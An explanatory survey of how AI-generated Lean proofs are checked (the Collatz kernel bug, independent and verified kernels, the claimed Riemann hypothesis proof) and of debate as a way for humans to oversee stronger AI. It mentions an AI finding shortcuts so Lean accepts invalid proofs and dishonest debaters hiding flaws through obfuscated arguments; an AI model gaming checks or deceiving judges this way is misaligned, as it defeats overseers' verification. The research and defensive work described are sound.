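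A mathematician who knows Lean would catch either mistake in two lines of code, but there are often more lines to read. Mathlib, the library that Lean users share, has over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, and human experts have checked them carefully. A statement that uses only those definitions can be short. If Mathlib doesn't define the objects a theorem is about, somebody has to define them, and any of the new definitions could be wrong. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

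The same problem affects the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's statement of the theorem is only a few lines long, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that don't belong to any of the infinite families. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, and Axiom's statement takes them from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

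Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. The proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes like the one in the Fermat example, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem too easy. For example, if a definition were loose enough to admit groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would still be true and could still be proved.

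### Does the code compile, and does it prove the statement?

Very large proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files.

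Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a claim for now without a proof, and an author can declare any claim to be an axiom. Both show up in the output of a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For a finished proof, the list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Other tricks are harder to spot. For example, Lean lets libraries define new notation, so a dishonest author could make a familiar-looking statement mean something much easier to prove.

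The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the reader or the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. The same precautions make sense for these proofs even if nobody intends to deceive, because an AI system under pressure to produce something that Lean accepts may find a shortcut that no honest author would look for.

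For such proofs the manual recommends a tool called `comparator`. Someone the reader trusts states the theorem, without proof, in a separate file called the challenge. `comparator` compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge, then runs the proof through one or more kernels. The reader no longer needs to trust the submitted code, but still has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox and `comparator` itself, and to assume that no single bug affects every kernel used.

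### Can a false proof get past the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The proof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept a proof of anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (August 2026) that the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

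The bug involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of object defined by the ways of building it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. A type is nested when its definition uses another inductive type, as in a tree where each branch point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel deals with a nested type by generating a simpler auxiliary type and checking that instead. If the definition included a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the parameter dropped out of the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it and could miss an invalid expression there.

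An independent kernel should have caught this. Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that caused it to accept that expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

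De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as people use current versions, since the false proof needed two different bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't start either.

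Two days later, however, de Moura reported that the developers had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, with help from an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity, and that nanoda had caught all of them. That is a better record than one failure suggests, although these bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from published false theorems.

Paulson also objects to the size of Lean's kernel, which has inductive types built in. Isabelle constructs them from a few basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. This is tedious for the developers, but it leaves much less code to trust. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Still, the Collatz bug was in the kind of code he thinks doesn't belong in a kernel, and the argument for trusting a kernel depends on its being small enough to get right.

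### Checkers that are themselves proved sound

A more thorough answer is to prove that the checker works. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, began trying to do this in July. In his first design, the checker would justify each of its steps in a simple logic based on set theory, producing a new certificate for every proof it accepted. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that this design could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

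His next checker, con-leche, has one proof that covers every run in advance. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all the definitions and theorems can be read as facts about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof and answers doubts about whether Lean's logic is sound. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

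The proof that con-leche is sound assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. The proof also seems circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. This would cause harm only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche and con-leche also had a mistake that a later false proof could use. Other kernels can check the proof about con-leche too.

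The more practical risk is that a bug in Lean's compiler could make con-leche faulty even if its source code is correct, because con-leche is written in Lean. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug. From October 2026, Lean shipped with both checkers and two others, nanoda and lean4lean. The soundness proof for lean4lean was still unfinished. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to, so for now these checkers are mostly a precaution.

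### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. The points where it equals 0, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Every negative even number is a zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof found with Claude as 175,187 files of Lean, with a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that there was no paper because a prose version drafted with Claude had grown past 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Mathematicians therefore couldn't start by reading the argument as they usually would, but they had the four questions Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

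#### The lines that people had to read

The first question was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Lightly rearranged, it reads:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every s at which zeta is 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to see what it does. Without the condition excluding negative even numbers, the statement is false, since zeta is 0 at −2, whose real part is not 1/2.

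The condition that s is not 1 excludes a point where the zeta function goes to infinity and so has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, however, and Mathlib's construction happens to give the zeta function a value of about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler first announced a formal statement without this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value isn't 0, the condition is unnecessary.

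Alpöge's code proves four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. These statements came with the release and had not been through Mathlib's vetting. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If the range included 0, both would be false, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

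A person has to read about twenty lines in total, plus the list of axioms. Those lines use names such as `riemannZeta`, so the reader also relies on the people who checked Mathlib's definitions. For a theorem about zeta, this is much safer than depending on 5,600 lines of new definitions.

#### The machine checks

Computers could answer the other three questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that by the time of the certification on 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documents the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the release. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the copy of Mathlib he compiled them with was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

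To establish that the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. `comparator` and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Then the kernels went through the proof:

| Checker | Relation to Lean's official kernel | Verdict on the full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The original | Accepted all 175,187 files |
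| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted, in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the original closely | Accepted, after Sutherland raised a time limit for five files |
| con-leche | New design, proved sound | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted |

The five verdicts are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is ported from the official kernel's and had the same Collatz bug, and con-ron deliberately uses the same algorithm as con-leche. The strength of the evidence comes from the proof that con-leche is sound and from the different designs of the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche, since a false proof would have to get past all three.

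Some checks were still running when the certification came out. According to Maier, the official kernel had replayed every file, but on the morning of 22 November `comparator` had not finished running its kernels on the whole exported proof, and Buzzard was waiting for that result. Some checkers that came with a newer version of Lean could not process the proof because they couldn't read an older format or didn't support one of the types in it. These failures do not show an error in the proof.

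On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran `comparator` on it in its strictest mode, which uses every checker in the table and a second build of the official kernel that guards against memory errors. All of them accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's did, and his runs gave the same result. A small gap remains because the two releases use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent, although the top-level ones are the same.

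All this leaves very little room for doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### When the readable proof is a different proof

Most formal proofs come with a paper, and readers naturally assume that Lean has checked the argument in it. Lean has checked only the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how far apart the two can be, starting with this theorem:

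If x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.

They wrote a faulty proof of it. In their version, the cubic has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative in the given range. Both the factorisation and the claim about signs are wrong. At x = 0 the cubic is 1, but this factorisation gives −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem.

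They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only the written argument and knew that the Lean proof compiled would conclude that the argument was sound. As in the 16/64 example, a correct result makes a faulty method look sound, but here the model also corrected the mistake. Correcting it is a reasonable way to follow an instruction to make the code compile, and it helps someone who wants only the theorem.

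The same thing happens in research papers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in a finite time. The paper came with a Lean version. One step in the paper concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and an operation N⁻¹ that reverses a particular kind of differentiation. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F and its derivatives up to order r can reach. The two versions then read:

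Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper bounds m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem requires m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker, so it doesn't establish the paper's bound.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both treat F as a sum of waves with different frequencies. With four extra derivatives, a wave with frequency k contributes at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute at most about r/r³, or 1/r², and the total over all sizes is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder method that requires another derivative, which makes the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴. This doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is wrong. The extra derivative evidently doesn't matter for the final theorem, because the Lean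 proof reaches it without the sharper bound.

In another case the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region using one quantity, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses that quantity and a second one. The arguments for the two bounds also differ.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code is no evidence that OpenAI's written proof is right, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. Their point matters most to mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper. Anyone who cites the four-derivative bound, for example, is relying on a step that Lean never checked. Those who need only the final theorem can rely on Lean.

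Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. Mathematical prose can be ambiguous, and they prove that resolving the ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so people can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did themselves. When they asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the step about derivatives, it found the missing one in under four minutes.

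Sometimes the code doesn't cover the paper's main result. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October, and by Buzzard's count 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code didn't state the main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Asking the first of Buzzard's questions would reveal this.

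Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Riemann release avoided the problem because it had no written proof to mistranslate. The problem will return whenever someone writes a readable account of the Lean proof. Rubinstein's guide identifies which of its inputs come from the Lean code, so readers can look those up, but no kernel has checked the prose that connects them.

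## Interactive proofs and debate as ways to check a stronger reasoner

A proof assistant checks every inference in a proof, so someone must first write the whole proof as code. A verifier who can ask questions sometimes needs much less than a full proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a much stronger prover randomly chosen questions, and can become almost certain of an answer it could never have worked out itself. Debate between two AI systems is meant to do something similar for claims in ordinary language, with a person as the verifier.

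### Checking a sum without adding it up

Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to add up. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets a verifier check the total in 100 short rounds.

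A two-variable example shows how it works. Let f(x, y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The four values are f(0, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 3, so the true total is 4. Suppose the verifier can't add up four numbers but can compute f at a single point.

1. The prover claims that the total is 4.
2. The prover adds up f over y only, leaves x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 4X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 0 + 4 = 4, and sees that this matches the claim.
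3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. If 4X is right, then the values of f with x = 5 must add up to 20.
4. The prover sends f with x = 5, which is 5 + 10Y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as required.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's expression gives 5 + 70 = 75. The verifier works out f(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 and accepts.

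Suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. It can't send 4X, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4, but it could send 10X, whose values add up to 10. Two different expressions of this kind are equal at one point at most, and 10X equals 4X only at 0. So when the verifier picks 5, the prover is committed to a new false claim, that the values with x = 5 add up to 50. It might then send 5 + 40Y, which passes the next test. At 7 this gives 285, or 83 modulo 101, but f(5, 7) is 75, so the verifier rejects the claim.

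A cheating prover succeeds only if a random pick lands on a point where the false expression and the true one agree. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 in each of the two rounds, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Replacing 101 with a prime near 2⁶¹ brings this below 1 in 10¹⁸. The picks have to be random because a prover who knew that the next one was 5 could send an expression that gives a total of 10 and still equals 20 at 5.

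### Three theorems about weak verifiers

In 1990 Adi Shamir used the idea behind sum-check to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems for which a fast verifier can check the answer by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time and memory needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, working out who wins a board game with a turn limit can require searching through more positions than there are atoms in the universe, but a prover who has done the search could convince a verifier who only has a laptop.

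The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, from 1992, is about written proofs. Any formal proof can be rewritten, without becoming unreasonably long, so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The verifier accepts a correct proof. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects any supposed proof at least half the time, and 30 repetitions reduce the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion. The rewriting stores the proof as values of polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so an error in one line of the original affects a large share of the new version.

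A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Suppose a prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The prover shuffles the colours at random (every red country might become blue, for example) and puts each country's colour in a locked box. The verifier names two neighbouring countries, and the prover opens their boxes. If the colours match, the prover has failed. Otherwise they repeat the process with a fresh shuffle.

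If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail the check in every round, so the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching it each time. After 2,000 rounds, the chance that a cheating prover goes uncaught is less than 1 in 500 million. The verifier sees only pairs of different colours in random order, which anyone could make up without knowing a colouring.

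Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any claim with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the claim is true but reveals nothing else. In principle, someone with a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis could convince every mathematician that they had one without revealing anything about why the hypothesis is true.

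### AI safety via debate

All three theorems need an exactly stated claim, such as one about a formula or a map. For less exact questions, such as "Should we interview Eve for this job?", *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed replacing the verifier's random questions with an opponent who has a reason to look for the weak point in an argument.

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

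Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether Bob is right about the two weeks, without having compared every destination or even thought of the passport. The possible points and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides chose their strongest replies, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two professionals is evidence about which is the better player.

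Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

#### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues studied how far debate could go in principle by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm and assuming that both debaters play perfectly. With one adviser, this judge can answer not only the questions it could solve alone but also those whose answers have a short certificate it can check, such as the factors of a number. With two opposing debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

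Counting primes shows why an opponent helps the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. There is no obvious short proof of this. But Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too. Bob picks a half that he says is wrong, and Alice divides it again. After about 30 divisions, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can win if and only if Alice's total was wrong.

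The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit with a million logic gates can compute the answer, about 23 bits are enough.

#### What the judge must be able to do

The judge has to rule correctly on the point the debate ends with and see how it bears on the question, but doesn't need to know the answer or be able to find the flaw in a bad one. A judge who rewards confidence or length will train the debaters to be confident or long-winded. The judge also needs some access to the facts. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

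Irving and colleagues tested debate only on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters revealed pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel or argue over its meaning, so this was a much easier setting than a debate in words.

### Obfuscated arguments

The complexity analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano wanted to know whether debate would work with real debaters, so they ran debates with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an early stage of this work. Debaters argued over physics problems that were too hard for the judges, who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. One debater defended the right answer and the other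 a wrong one, and the researchers looked for rules under which the honest debater would win.

The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague term and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. If the copy explains the term differently, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. When the debaters were human, a teammate played the copy.

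The researchers found no rule that stopped a dishonest debater from using an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion, in which nearly every step is correct and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and can say that there must be a mistake, but can't point to it. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied.

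#### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Someone can build a faulty argument without knowing where the fault is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. There are quick ways to show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 15 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem 2¹⁴ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. It leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5.

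Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can quickly establish that the number isn't prime. To defend her claim, Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. She is wrong about at least one range, but to know which, Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and the security of much encryption depends on nobody being able to find that out. If he guesses a range, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

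Alice can also do this without secret primes. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. She then argues for F in two steps, first that A is true, and second that if A is true, so is F. Since F is false, exactly one step is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split each step again in the same way, and after about 13 rounds she has roughly 10,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong.

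A judge who checks 100 of the 10,000 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding the bad one, so spot checks are as weak here as they are for the Fermat code. Debate was supposed to avoid this problem, because an opponent who knew where the flaw was could show it to the judge. If the opponent doesn't know, the debate adds nothing to random checking. Random checking is much more useful when errors are common. If 100 of the 10,000 steps were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63% of the time.

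#### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

Ruling against every long argument that the other side disputes would stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but it would also reject some true conclusions that need long arguments in which every step matters. A dishonest debater can reply to one of these arguments that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will probably all be correct in both cases. A judge who trusts long arguments instead will accept some false conclusions.

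An honest debater might recognise that an argument is suspicious but be unable to explain why. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may feel that an approach is making a problem messier than it needs to be, but find this hard to prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to that standard in steps a layperson could check. Ramanujan's intuitions present a similar difficulty. The problem affects amplification as well as debate, because amplification builds an answer from smaller questions, and the model may not be able to answer all of them reliably.

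### Why the PCP theorem doesn't solve this

The PCP theorem turns a proof with one bad step into one with errors almost everywhere. This seems useful to the judge, but it works only for steps that a computer can check by a fixed rule. No such rule exists for a claim such as "these test flights are similar enough to normal service to show that the wing is safe." If people could write every step of an argument so that a computer could check it, the proof checker Lean could do so without the theorem.

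The rewriting also produces questions that a human judge can't answer. In the sum-check example, the original sum used only x = 0 and x = 1, but the verifier could ask for the value of f at x = 5 because the formula has a value there. Suppose instead that 0 means "this study is sound" and 1 means "this study is flawed". A person can choose between the two but can't say what the answer would be at 5.

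The honest debater could not answer such questions either. A single symbol of the rewritten proof can depend on a large part of the original, so producing it requires the full argument with every step worked out. Irving makes a related point in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. He says that rewriting a problem with polynomials would always create plenty of independent evidence, so their theory must also require the debater to know the answers to the questions it raises.

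### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument before Bob replies, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can find a bad step by checking them all, and the judge looks only at the step he says is wrong.

The method is called doubly efficient because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to carry out the argument once, even if the opponent has far more computing power. In the 2018 version, the honest debater could need an exponential number of steps.

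The argument is hard to write. For a large change to a computer program, Alice would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An AI system may also reach a conclusion through shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, and explaining that conclusion in steps people can judge might take far longer than reaching it. The original proposal was appealing because debaters could expand only the disputed part of the argument.

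### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep that advantage without making Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of them is false, so the main claim fails. Alice now has to find a mistake in his estimates. For simplicity, assume that the judge can settle a subclaim immediately, and that Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she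 knows no more about the flaw than Bob does.

In the full protocol, Alice splits the subclaim she has chosen into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those too. Alice earns a reward in each round if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted. A human judge decides only the last and smallest claim. The rewards grow each round, so if Bob first lies about a true claim and later has to answer truthfully, Alice gains more in that round than she lost in earlier ones.

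Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice can't do well on average against a suitable Bob who uses somewhat more computing power than she does. An honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum score against any Bob if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable.

#### The stability assumption

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related to one another, so a smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

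For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A proof in which all ten steps must be right is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ = 10. By the same reasoning, a proof with 10,000 steps has ρ = 10,000.

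The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. If each round splits every claim into ten subclaims, four rounds produce 10,000 smallest claims. If ρ is 2, training takes on the order of 16 debates. If every step matters, ρ is 10 and training takes on the order of 10,000 debates, so debate saves nothing over checking every smallest claim.

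The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, because Bob could otherwise deceive the judge by being slightly wrong about many subclaims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. In those debates, they suggest, people should be suspicious of an argument that needs many uncertain points to be exactly right.

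#### Does it solve the problem?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original question was how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. Everyone already knew that a judge could stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She thinks the new protocol doesn't solve her original examples, and she points out that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving agreed with her broader assessment. It is still an open question how often honest debaters can find a stable argument for something they know.

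The theorem also does not provide a method for training Bob. Its proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. This shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find one. The bound on his size also grows by a factor of about eight for each extra subclaim in a round. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in the original theorem's definition of stability; the corrected version is from July 2026.

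Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob may need access to Alice's reasoning or to everything she has seen. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Experiments with human judges

Barnes would like experiments to test whether well-trained judges who engage closely with a debate reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving agrees that experimental design matters, and thinks most experiments since Barnes's have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Recent experiments have mostly tested the more basic question of whether hearing two sides helps.

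Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe mixed results from earlier studies of debate. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

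For their own five experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people in total, so that about half began with a mistaken belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

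Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). So debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but guessing between two statements gives 50%, which makes 57.6% a weak basis for supervising anything important. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

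Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges, with these results when they didn't instruct the models to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate couldn't help them as much as it could help people. Gemma's result is more worrying because the model did no better than guessing after reading the debates.

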